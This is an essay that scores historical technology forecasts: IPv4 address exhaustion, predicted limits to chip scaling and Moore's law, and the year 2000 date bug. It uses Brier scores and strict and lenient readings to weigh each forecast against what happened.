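In his 1995 column, Metcalfe also warned that early moves to a new Internet Protocol would make parts of the network incompatible during 1996. Engineers were planning the new protocol because they expected to run out of addresses, the numbers computers use to find each other on the internet. IPv4, the version then in use, has room for 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion.

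Several engineers projected the shortage in the 1990s. *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* (Bradner and Mankin, 1995) recounts an August 1990 projection that one popular size of address block would run out by March 1994. It did not, because engineers began handing out blocks in more flexible sizes in 1993. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, then set up a working group to estimate how long the whole supply would last. Under its charter, the group was to base its estimate on "currently known and available" technologies (IETF, *Concluded WG Address Lifetime Expectations (ale)*). The forecast was therefore conditional from the start, and a new technology that saved addresses would have excused an inaccurate estimate.

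The group knew how uncertain its curves were. *Minutes of the Address Lifetime Expectations Working Group (ALE)* (Bos, 1994) records that members also worried about routing tables, the lists routers use to find destinations. Lines on one graph reached a million routes within several years, which one of the chairs called "scary". But any allowance for the new block sizes was guesswork because nobody had data yet. Twenty years later the tables held only about half a million routes.

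The group did better on addresses. Bradner and Mankin reported its estimate that the supply would run out between 2005 and 2011. Wilson's *IPv4 Address Lifetime* later gave the prediction as 2008 to 2011, which makes the estimate look more precise than it was.

By 2003 some people in the industry thought the warnings were overdone. Geoff Huston, an Australian network researcher, complained in The ISP Column (2003) about regular "dire reports that the IPv4 sky is falling". He extrapolated from records of past allocations and concluded that the remaining addresses might last roughly two more decades. In *IPv4* (Huston, 2003), he warned that new technologies or some "explosive expansion of the network" would affect the result. He revised the work the next year in *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy Revisited* (Huston, 2004), which he called a personal contribution, noting that the registries that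 hand out addresses do not make forecasts. He kept updating his model as demand rose, and by about 2007 it projected exhaustion around 2010 or 2011.

The central pool emptied on 3 February 2011, when the organisation that managed it gave the five regional registries the last five blocks, each of about 16.8 million addresses. The 1994 estimate was therefore correct, though only just, and its range was seven years wide. Huston's 2003 estimate was out by around a decade despite nine more years of data, probably because he fitted curves to the quiet years after the dot-com crash, just before broadband and smartphones increased demand. His caveat covered this possibility, so he was less overconfident than his central date suggests.

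The exhaustion of the central pool is the right event to date, because Huston's 2004 presentation describes the aim of the 1990s work as dating the exhaustion of "the unallocated address pool". A judge could instead use a regional registry's date. The registry for Asia and the Pacific reached its last reserved block in April 2011, the North American one ran out in September 2015, and the European one ran out in November 2019.

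The internet kept growing after the date of exhaustion, when many people had expected it to stop. The International Telecommunication Union counted about two billion people online at the end of 2010 and about six billion in 2025. People also had many more devices each by then.

This was possible because many devices can share one public address. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the house. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with the public one, adds a port number, and records which device that port number belongs to. The reply comes back to the same port, and the router uses that record to send the page to the laptop. Each address has 65,536 port numbers, so an internet provider can use the same method on a larger scale. If it reserves 1,000 ports for each household, it can put about 65 households behind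 a single address.

Owners of unused addresses also began to sell them. In 2011 Microsoft agreed to buy 666,624 addresses from Nortel, a bankrupt telecoms company, for $7.5 million, or about $11 each. A decade later the price had passed $50. Meanwhile the replacement protocol, IPv6, spread slowly, and by 2025 it carried nearly half of the connections to Google.

So the engineers were right about the date, but anyone who inferred a breakdown from it was wrong. Scoring the event and the consequence as one claim would hide this difference. Suppose someone in 1994 gave a 90% chance that the pool would empty by the end of 2011 and a 90% chance that, if it did, the internet would stop growing. The combined claim has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is false, so its Brier score is 0.66. Scored separately, the first claim gets 0.01 and the second gets 0.81, which shows that the forecaster estimated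 demand well but misjudged how people would respond to a shortage.

The second claim, about what would follow once the pool emptied, can be scored only because the pool did empty. The shortage caused some harm, since sharing addresses makes it harder to run a server at home, and blocking one abusive customer can cut off dozens of others. A forecast that growth would become more expensive would have been right.

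### Chips that got denser but not faster

Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Engineers have been predicting the end of this trend, known as Moore's law, for most of the time since. Many gave a size below which transistors, the switches that chips are made of, could not shrink.

In 1962 J. Torkel Wallmark and Sanford Marcus of RCA estimated that heat, cosmic rays and random variation in the material would keep practical devices from getting smaller than about 10 micrometres (0.01 millimetres). Intel was making chips with 6-micrometre features by 1974. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a transistor's channel could be no shorter than about a quarter of a micrometre. That was optimistic at the time, about a tenth of what manufacturers could then make, but Intel passed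 the limit in the late 1990s.

Another set of forecasts concerned optical lithography, in which a machine prints the circuit onto silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. Around 1980 many engineers expected it to give out near one micrometre and thought that X-rays or electron beams would replace it. The smallest feature such a machine can print is roughly

feature size = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k measures how much the rest of the process blurs the image. A leading machine of the late 1970s had a wavelength of 436 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), an NA of 0.28 and a k of about 0.8, which gives 1,250 nanometres, or 1.25 micrometres. With those numbers, one micrometre looks like a sensible place to expect trouble.

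By about 2010, engineers were using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, had raised the NA to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the chip, and had lowered k to about 0.28. Together these changes allowed features as small as 40 nanometres, a twenty-fifth of the supposed limit. Engineers then printed still finer patterns by exposing the same layer more than once. Since 2019 the most advanced factories have also used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which needs mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs it. If "optical" means using light that passes through lenses, optical lithography has arguably begun to give way, but it lasted almost four decades longer than people expected in 1980, and factories still use it for most layers of a chip.

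Newer forecasts are harder to judge because the names of chip generations no longer refer to physical lengths. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then working for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, expected Moore's law to end in 2020 or perhaps 2022, at the 7- or 5-nanometre generation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of "3-nanometre" chips at the end of December 2022 and of "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025. These names don't show that Colwell was wrong, because industry roadmaps put the gate of a "2-nanometre" transistor, the part that switches it on and off, at about 14 nanometres long, with neighbouring gates about 45 nanometres apart.

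The choice of measure matters even more for forecasts from around 2000. In September 1999 Paul Packan, an engineer at Intel, warned in the journal Science that transistors were approaching several limits with no known solution, and that the performance gains of the previous twenty years would be very hard to continue. Many readers took this to mean that the gains would stop, though he did not say so. A scorer might restate the warning as "the trend in chips will break within about five years".

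The prediction was right about clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel sold a 16-megahertz processor in 1985 and a 3.8-gigahertz one in November 2004, a clock speed more than 200 times as high. It had cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version a month earlier. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, an increase of only about 60%.

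The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of what it was, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. C falls to 0.7 and f can rise by a factor of 1.4, so at a constant voltage each transistor uses as much power as before and the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. For decades designers avoided this by lowering the voltage to 0.7 as well, which halved the power of each transistor. By the mid-2000s the voltage was near one volt, and going much lower either made transistors slow or made them leak current when they were supposed to be off. Designers stopped raising the clock speed and put several processors on each chip.

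The same forecast was wrong when judged by transistor counts. A 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that went on sale in 2022, has 80 billion. That 640-fold increase corresponds to a doubling about every two years, as Moore said. The comparison overstates the progress, though, because the H100 is about seven times as large. Transistors per square millimetre increased by a factor of about 88, which is a doubling every 2.9 years. Comparing the H100 with Intel's biggest server chip of 2004 gives a doubling in the total count every two and a half years.

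In 2026 people still disagreed about whether Moore's law had ended. TSMC advertised its "2-nanometre" process as fitting about 15% more transistors into a typical chip than the version before it, so density was still rising, but much more slowly than the doubling Moore had predicted. Both TSMC and Intel had moved to a new kind of transistor, with the gate surrounding the channel on all sides, and Intel began selling laptop processors built this way in January 2026.

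In 2022 two chief executives judged Moore's law by different measures and reached opposite conclusions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, defending the price of his company's graphics cards, called it dead and pointed to the rising cost of silicon wafers. Within days Intel's Pat Gelsinger called it alive and well, though by the end of 2023 he put the doubling time at closer to three years. Both had a commercial interest in the question. Huang's focus on cost has some basis in Moore's 1965 article, which was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Some engineers argue that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in the early 2010s.

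When a forecaster predicts the end of Moore's law but doesn't specify a measure, it is usually fairest to score the forecast by whatever the forecaster's argument was about. Packan's argument was about the performance of individual transistors, so clock speed is a better test of his warning than the number of transistors on a chip.

The table applies both kinds of verdict to five of the claims.

| Claim | Criterion | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
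|---|---|---|---|
| The internet will collapse in 1996 (Metcalfe, 1995) | Strict: one outage of a billion user-hours. Lenient: 50,000 people cut off for over an hour | Wrong | Right |
| IPv4 addresses will run out between 2005 and 2011 (working group, 1994) | Both: the central pool empties in those years | Right | Right |
| The address shortage will stop the internet growing | Strict: the number of users stops rising. Lenient: growth becomes more expensive | Wrong | Right |
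| Optical lithography will give out near one micrometre (common view, about 1980) | Strict: no production below one micrometre. Lenient: none below half a micrometre | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moore's law will end by 2022 (Colwell, 2013) | Strict: no generation follows "5-nanometre" chips. Lenient: density stops doubling every two years | Wrong | Right |

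## The year 2000 computer problem: predictions and outcomes

The forecasts about the year 2000 problem all had the same fixed deadline. They ranged from the end of civilization to nothing worth mentioning. Several forecasters were wrong because they misjudged which machines relied on the date, so this section starts by explaining the fault.

### How the fault worked

Programmers began leaving the century out of dates when storage was scarce. A punched card held 80 characters, and a two-digit year shortened a date from eight characters to six. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s. According to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), he told Congress in 1998 that nobody had expected the programs to last more than a few years. Martyn Thomas had led the Y2K work of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the repairs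 at first hand but also had a reason to defend them.

Programs that stored years as two digits could miscalculate ages when the dates fell in different centuries. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95 = 4. In 2000, the same subtraction gave 00 − 95 = −95, and a program that ignored the minus sign would make the child 95 years old. Something like this happened at the German Opera in Berlin, where the payroll software treated employees' young children as 95-year-olds and withheld a family subsidy.

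Date comparisons also failed. Because 00 is less than 99, a bank card valid until 2000 appeared to have expired long ago. In the last week of 1999, card machines in British shops began rejecting cards because their software checked dates four working days ahead, which fell in the new year. Some programmers had also used 99 to mark the last record in a file, or 00 to mark records to skip, so a program could treat an ordinary date as one of these markers.

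Personal computers kept time while switched off with a battery-powered clock chip that advanced only the last two digits of the year. The century was stored in a separate memory location, normally set to 19, so many machines started up on 1 January 2000 with the year 1900. Microsoft's DOS operating system accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099 and replaced the 1900 date with one in early 1980. Thomas gives that date as 1 April, but he may have read the American "1-4-1980" in British order. The list of failures compiled by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem includes a federal building in Chicago whose energy system displayed 4 January 1980. Many owners only had to set the date once by hand. Others had start-up software that kept returning to 1994, and they had to replace the software or the whole machine.

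The greatest alarm was over embedded systems, the small computers inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and production lines. Most of them did not use the date. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 did, and that 4% of those, or about three, had trouble with the year 2000. But a single faulty controller could stop a plant. On 31 December 1996 an Australasian aluminium plant shut down, damaging equipment, because its controllers subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366. Since 1996 was a leap year, the result that day was zero, and the program accepted only positive numbers.

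Leap years caused a further problem in 2000. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. Programmers who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right by luck, while those who also knew the rule about 100, but not the one about 400, left out 29 February.

### Four digits or a window

Programmers could remove the ambiguity permanently by storing every year with four digits, but they had to change files, databases and programs together, and coordinate with every other company that exchanged data with theirs.

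A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the two-digit data alone and added a rule for working out the century. In Thomas's example, the rule is

year = 2000 + yy if yy is below 20, and 1900 + yy otherwise

where yy is the stored two-digit year. Someone born in 1960 has a birth year of 60, which becomes 1960, and a current year of 00 becomes 2000, so the program correctly calculates an age of 40. In 2020, however, the current year is 20, which the rule turns into 1920, and the same person's age comes out as −40. The repair had postponed the error by twenty years.

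A later cut-off, such as 50, delayed the fix's expiry but made programs misread older dates, so someone born in 1935 would appear to have been born in 2035. Two companies with different cut-offs could also interpret the same two-digit year as dates a century apart. Some programmers used a window that moved forward with the current date, which avoided a fixed expiry but still could not cover more than a hundred years.

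Other organisations set their computers' clocks back. The year 1972 worked well because it was also a leap year and its dates fell on the same weekdays as in 2000. The Senate committee warned that these computers would eventually need a permanent repair.

Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems would fail as their windows ran out. A few systems did fail in January 2020, but it is hard to connect those failures to repairs from the 1990s. Parking meters across New York City stopped taking cards on 1 January because the payment software contained an end date that nobody had updated. Splunk, a company that sells software for searching computer logs, had warned customers that unpatched copies would stop recognizing two-digit years on the same day. Splunk dates from 2003, so its programmers had repeated the old mistake after 2000. If many windows from the 1990s did expire in 2020,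 their owners mostly dealt with them without public notice.

### What failed in 2000

Most of the failures were small. Maps from the French weather service showed the date as 01/01/19100, probably because the software added 1 to 99 and printed the result after a fixed "19". A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for a hundred years. Eight hundred slot machines shut down at a Delaware racetrack. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900, and about 900 families in the country lost their heating. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, was one day late in paying out $50 million.

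Two failures on Thomas's list were more serious. At midnight Greenwich time the Pentagon lost all ability to process data from intelligence satellites. A botched Y2K repair caused the outage, which lasted two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards only a trickle of data came through from five satellites. The Senate committee called the outage the "degradation of a spy satellite system" but still concluded that no Y2K problem had caused serious disruption. That conclusion is fair if disruption means trouble the public could notice, but a military commander might have disagreed.

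The other serious failure was in PathLAN, a pathology system used by nine British hospitals. From January 2000 it got women's dates of birth wrong. A pregnant woman's age affects the estimated risk that her baby will have Down's syndrome, so the error produced plausible but wrong results. More than 150 women received them, and women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The fault emerged only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The committee published its final report on 29 February 2000 and then disbanded, too early to take account of this case.

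### Failures that nobody reported

Official counts were too low even for January. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), backed by the United Nations and the World Bank, coordinated the work of more than 170 governments and collected countries' reports of problems. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported no incidents on the Center's website although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. They included Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Great Britain and Norway. Norway had failures in hospital X-ray machines, cash machines and the tills at some 7-Eleven shops.

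According to the committee, companies and governments gained nothing by announcing a fault they could fix quietly. Surveys before the date change support this. Quiggin notes that an American presidential council found over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, while the public knew about almost none of them.

The Senate committee's own list contains errors that inflate the count. The committee had not verified the incidents or established that Y2K had caused them. One entry is an emergency telephone failure in Minneapolis on 30 January, although the listed cause is a system upgrade. South Korea appears twice under different names, with what look like the same heating failure and the same trouble at an aluminium plant. The number of entries is therefore a poor estimate of the number of Y2K failures, and could be too high or too low.

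Forecasts of collapse are easy to judge despite the gaps in the record, because nobody could have hidden a national power cut or a run of bank failures. But a forecaster who expected thousands of small faults may have been right without the record showing it.

### Collapse and recession

The most extreme forecast was the end of the world as we know it, which people online shortened to TEOTWAWKI. Ed and Jennifer Yourdon, who ran a popular Y2K website, did not go that far, but they wrote that Y2K would be "much more pervasive and serious" than most disasters in modern history. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* quoted their forecast a year later. Both forecasts were wrong by any reasonable criterion.

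People who prepared for a collapse were not necessarily predicting one. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well in 1996, partly because of Y2K. But he was sceptical of the extreme predictions, having heard computer salesmen make similar claims about other disasters. His purchase was a precaution against an unlikely event, so a scorer should not count it as a forecast.

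In April 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni gave a 60% chance of a global recession, according to American Banker's *How high a penalty try global recession*. Three months later he raised this to 70%, saying he was no longer confident that there was enough time to avoid it.

American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998) also includes much of the detail needed to score the forecast, which shorter versions leave out. Yardeni thought the recession could be as bad as the one of 1973–74 or worse, with American output falling by 5% over 12 to 24 months from late 1999. He suggested this could happen if banks stopped lending to companies whose computers looked likely to fail.

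American output grew by about 4% in 2000, and world output also grew. A recession began in the United States in March 2001, within the longer of his two periods, but output fell by less than 1% and the main cause was the end of the boom in technology investment. The forecast was therefore wrong under both a strict and a lenient reading. Its Brier score is 0.49 at 70%, which is worse than the 0.36 it would have received at his first estimate of 60%.

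Yardeni's later forecasts are harder to excuse. In July 1998 he could fairly complain that companies and governments were disclosing very little, but by mid-December 1999 there was much more evidence. IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K Related Recession Unlikely* (2000) reports that he was still predicting a steep drop in growth for the first half of 2000 at that point. He did concede quickly. On 3 January 2000 he promised to say he was wrong if the next few days went smoothly, and three days later the New York Times reported that he had done so.

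### A forecast with four outcomes

Anderson was one of the few people to give a complete set of probabilities, which he presented to a university seminar in July 1998 and describes in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999). He gave a 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours, and a 15% chance of lesser disruption, such as failures of local utilities. He put the chance of indirect harm from business failures overseas at 60% and the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at 20%.

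The last of these came closest to what happened. On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, the squared errors for the four outcomes add up to

0.05² + 0.15² + 0.60² + (0.20 − 1)² = 1.025

Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 25% would have scored better, at 0.75. Anderson gave only 20% to the outcome that occurred, which added 0.64, the largest part of his penalty. The 60% he gave to trouble from abroad added another 0.36. His 5% forecast of serious national disruption, the public's main worry, scores an excellent 0.0025 on the usual scale.

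Anderson thought that overseas failures would most likely affect Cambridge by ending the rise in share prices. Technology shares did start to fall in March 2000, but no wave of Y2K failures had caused the fall, so his forecast does not count as correct.

By 11 December 1999 he had changed his mind. After studying a survey of Cambridge's departments and colleges, which used everything from office computers to particle accelerators, he expected that many things might break but that few of the failures would matter much. He was right about that. He still thought that air transport might be "mildly chaotic for a few months", but this did not happen.

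### What officials expected

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, in February 1999. The report opens with a letter admitting that the committee "cannot predict what will occur on January 1, 2000". The committee nevertheless thought a prolonged nationwide blackout unlikely, expected cash machines to work, and assured readers that planes would not fall out of the sky, and all three predictions were correct.

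Its predictions of trouble were less successful. It predicted that disruptions would occur and that some "may be significant", a phrase that almost no outcome could prove wrong. It also stated flatly that the federal government would not finish repairing and testing all of its most important systems in time. By the end of 1999, officials reported that more than 99% were ready. The forecast was strictly correct, because some systems were not ready, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a warning of widespread unreadiness.

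The committee was most worried about other countries, where it thought the situation might be "even more tumultuous". A year later it effectively conceded that this forecast was wrong, calling the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

The estimate that changed most was for embedded chips. According to the committee's final report, projections in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2–3%, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. The company could have expected 800 to 1,200 failures at the earlier rate and probably none at the later one.

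Some of that difference may come from what people counted as a failure, since a chip that records the wrong date fails a compliance test but may not stop the machine. The lower figure was also a projection, and there is no count of failed chips to check it against. The Brier score is a poor guide too. A forecaster who gave every chip a 2.5% chance of failing would score about 0.0006 per chip, which is nearly perfect, even though the estimate was 2,500 times too high. Comparing the expected number of failures with the actual number is more useful when failures are this rare.

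As the date approached, governments became more confident about their own countries. Quiggin describes official bulletins saying that repairs had largely solved the problem and that only minor disruptions would follow. These forecasts were right. But some of the same governments expected trouble elsewhere. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries and partly carried out the plans. On 8 November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body that campaigned for Y2K repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks, but nothing happened there that justified staying away.

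The International Y2K Cooperation Center's forecast for the world as a whole was more accurate. By its own account, the Center published three reports, starting in September 1999, that predicted few, if any, serious disruptions and no nuclear safety incidents. It also expected some problems with medical devices and government services, and hospitals and public offices do appear often on the lists of failures.

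The Center's forecast about nuclear safety probably stands, although Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. His source is a news item that is no longer online, and an unplanned shutdown is not necessarily a safety incident. The Senate committee recorded only minor glitches at seven American nuclear plants, in systems unrelated to safety, and a fault in Ukraine that cut a plant's output by 45%. The Center's forecast was easier than Yardeni's because the Center made it less than four months before the date and was in touch with officials in most countries.

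### The sceptics

A small group, whom others called Pollyannas, expected almost nothing to happen. Quiggin, a member of the group, recalls 25 years later in *Y2K* that they predicted a non-event even for businesses and countries that had made few repairs. They favoured repairing systems only after they failed, a policy known as fix on failure, except for critical systems that depended on exact timing.

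Sceptics cited how few problems had appeared in 1999 as part of their evidence. Many programs work with future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year early, so some faults should have appeared before January. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which Quiggin took to imply about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, he argued that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

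The absence of reported critical failures in 1999 is a good argument against a wave of disasters in 2000, but a weaker one against a single failure. If five critical systems were going to fail in 2000, Gartner's split of failures by year would imply about 2.7 such failures in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 7% if they were independent. If just one critical system was going to fail in 2000, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would be about 58%. The argument also assumes that the public would have heard about a critical failure, which is likely for a power station but less so for a spy satellite.

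The Pentagon's outage therefore counts against a forecast of no critical failures, but hardly against a forecast of few. Quiggin now describes his prediction as "few critical problems anywhere", and on that wording he was right. Even some sceptics had expected more problems. Peter Bowditch, who followed the Australian government's alerts through the night, was amazed at how little went wrong.

| Forecast | Criterion | Verdict |
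|---|---|---|
| Society will collapse (survivalists) | Essential services fail for weeks in several countries | Wrong |
| Y2K will be worse than most modern disasters (Ed and Jennifer Yourdon) | Deaths or losses on the scale of a major disaster | Wrong |
| 70% chance of a global recession (Yardeni, July 1998) | Strict: American output falls by about 5%. Lenient: world output falls in 2000 | Wrong on both; Brier score 0.49 |
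| 5% chance of serious national disruption in Britain (Anderson, July 1998) | A long national power cut, or a failure of banking or benefit payments | Did not happen; Brier score 0.0025 |
| 60% chance of indirect harm to Britain from overseas failures (Anderson, July 1998) | Shortages or financial losses traceable to Y2K failures abroad | Did not happen; Brier score 0.36 |
| No national collapse in the United States, but some disruptions, possibly significant (Senate committee, February 1999) | National services keep running; some faults occur | Right, though "possibly significant" is too vague to score |
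| 2–3% of embedded chips will fail (projections of late 1998 and early 1999) | Rate projected from tests in late 1999 | Too high by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Travellers should avoid Italy and Germany (Taskforce 2000, November 1999) | Serious disruption in those countries | Wrong |
| Only minor disruption at home (governments, late 1999) | No essential service fails nationally | Right |
| Few, if any, serious disruptions worldwide (International Y2K Cooperation Center, from September 1999) | No essential service fails across a country | Right |
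| A non-event, even for the unprepared (Quiggin, 1999) | Strict: no critical system fails. Lenient: few do | Wrong on the strict reading, right on the lenient one |

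## Telling a false alarm from a prevented failure

The lack of major Y2K failures in January 2000 is consistent with both a prevented failure and a false alarm. When people act on a warning, they remove most of the evidence that could have shown whether it was right.

Suppose a scorer begins by thinking the two explanations equally likely. If the danger was real and the repairs were thorough, the chance of a quiet January might have been 90%. If the danger was never real, it might have been 99%. After the quiet January, the scorer should put the chance that the danger was real at

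(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

which is hardly different from the 50% the scorer started with.

The scorer needs a case where the two explanations lead to different results, ideally two copies of the same system when people have repaired only one. The leap-year fault of 1996 provides such a pair. The aluminium plant whose controllers shut it down that 31 December had a sister plant in Tasmania running the same software. According to an account that Thomas reprints, staff in Tasmania heard about the shutdown in time to override their own controllers by hand, which saved millions of dollars. The override almost certainly prevented a failure, and it cost little. Y2K itself produced hardly any comparisons this close, so people have had to argue from rougher ones.

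### Countries and firms that did little

The sceptics' main evidence came from places that had barely prepared. Quiggin describes Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and whose Y2K chief thought only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Eastern Europe, the poorer countries, and many small firms and schools almost entirely ignored the problem. These places did not have far more trouble than the United States or Britain, although they should have if unrepaired computers were as dangerous as the warnings implied.

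This surprised people in the business. Shortly before the date change, an analyst at the consultancy Giga Information Group told Computerworld it was "ridiculous" to think that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready when the United States had needed five or six years. Afterwards Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international banking group on Y2K, said the success of the late starters was a question "plaguing all of us", according to a news article reposted by the Cult Education Institute.

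Defenders of the repairs replied that Italy had done more than its government knew. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Umpleby (2001) reported on a January 2000 conference of Y2K managers. Italy's coordinator had spent several months without an office, staff or budget. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies that depended on the utilities had been working with them, but apparently nobody had told the government. Motorola, for example, paid overtime for support staff who kept paging and radio networks in Italy running.

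Spending figures are also evidence against the idea that Italy did nothing. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared countries with a "Y2K Spending Index", which divides a country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines. The Center used telephone lines as a proxy for digital systems, which nobody had counted. Thomas reprints three of the results.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
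|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $0.1 billion | 2.6 million | about $38 |

On this index, Italy spent half as much as the United States, but the index leaves out spending before 1999, when American companies did much of their work. The research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), the source of the spending estimates, put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, it spent only about an eighth as much as the United States.

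However, a dollar bought much more repair by 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that fixing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that automated tools later cut this to a few cents. At five cents a line instead of $1.50, a late starter could repair the same program for a thirtieth of the money. The index therefore shows that Italy made a real effort, but it doesn't measure how much of its software Italy repaired.

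Bulgaria is a better case for Quiggin than Italy. It spent $2 per line, against $318 in Sweden, a difference too large to be explained by cheap software tools. Bulgaria probably also had fewer computers per telephone, so spending per line would understate its effort.

The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. It also noted that most fixes outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks. If setting back a clock was enough to keep a system running, the warning about that system could have been correct even if an expensive repair wasn't needed yet.

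Late starters could also use what others had learned. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's Y2K work, gave lifts as his favourite example in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Engineers first assumed that lifts were at risk, and needed about a year of testing to find that they were not. After that, nobody else needed to worry much about them. American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency likewise published a guide in mid-1999 to the few systems at risk in a chemical plant.

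Quiggin had two objections to the borrowing argument. First, the official account had said that engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, and a check done elsewhere would not cover the devices in one's own building. Second, if borrowing worked so well, Australia could have done what Italy did.

The first objection is right about the original warning. Borrowing worked because the dangerous devices turned out to be few and easy to list, so the early fears about embedded systems were greatly exaggerated. The second objection can be partly answered. Somebody had to do the testing, and Koskinen argued that large banks, with millions of lines of code, would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999. But this doesn't explain why every rich English-speaking country had to test its own office equipment.

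Another reply was that the late starters depended less on computers. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used analogue controls, which did not use dates. Quiggin accepted that this was plausible for very poor countries but called it "absurd" for Italy. He added that countries with the oldest mainframes and programs should have suffered the most. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, conceded that the Pentagon might have wrongly assumed that other countries ran things as Americans did. If so, its warnings about those countries were partly false alarms, even if warnings about American banks were not.

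A whole country can be hard to put into one category, as Russia and Ukraine show. Umpleby says that the systems monitoring their nuclear reactors were not ready in spring 1999, and that American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment. The automatic systems at coal, oil and gas power stations also had Y2K faults, but operators ran the stations by hand. The repairs may have prevented some failures, while manual operation kept others from mattering. According to one report at the January conference, electricity use on New Year's Eve was a third of the normal level because of the holiday, so other plants easily made up the difference when some power equipment failed.

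Small firms are the sceptics' strongest case, because even Koskinen largely agreed with them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000), he was still warning on 2 January that most of the businesses at risk had five or fewer employees. Two weeks later he said many people had handled the problem "in an ad hoc way, at the end" and had come through well.

But the comparison includes few, if any, large banks that left their software alone. Guenier, who ran the British campaign body Taskforce 2000, wrote in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that he knew of no organisation that had examined the problem carefully and decided to ignore it. The scarcity of failures in unprepared places is good evidence that most small organisations did not need a comprehensive programme, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened to a New York bank that had not repaired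 its software.

### Failures due before 2000

Quiggin also cited the lack of reported critical failures in 1999, the year in which Gartner estimated 35% of failures would occur. He concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

Zero is a reasonable best estimate, but it needs a margin of error. If failures are independent and the expected number in a year is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). That chance drops to 5% when λ is about 3. A year without any critical failures is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 3 expected failures. Using Gartner's proportions, the upper limit for 2000 is

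3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6

So the record of 1999 could not rule out five or six critical failures in 2000.

Gartner's figures varied. In April 1999 it expected 25% of errors to occur that year, 55% in 2000 and 15% in 2001, according to Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999). The 55% share raises the upper limit for 2000 to 6.6 critical failures. Gartner also expected only about 10% of errors in the first two weeks of January 2000. A month later, Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) gave 8% for the same two weeks. With either figure, even the upper limit implies only about one critical failure in that period, so people who declared the problem over by mid-January were judging early by Gartner's timetable.

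A bigger problem is that Gartner's percentages may not apply to the systems people worried about most. According to the U.S. Senate committee's first report, the model used data from over 15,000 companies and government bodies, and much of what they ran was presumably ordinary business software. An accounting program can fail a year early because it processes future dates, while a pump controller that uses only the current date can't. A Gartner chart in the committee's final report shows a separate spike in embedded-system failures around the date change. If only 5% of such failures were due in 1999, an upper limit of 3 for that year would allow 57 later.

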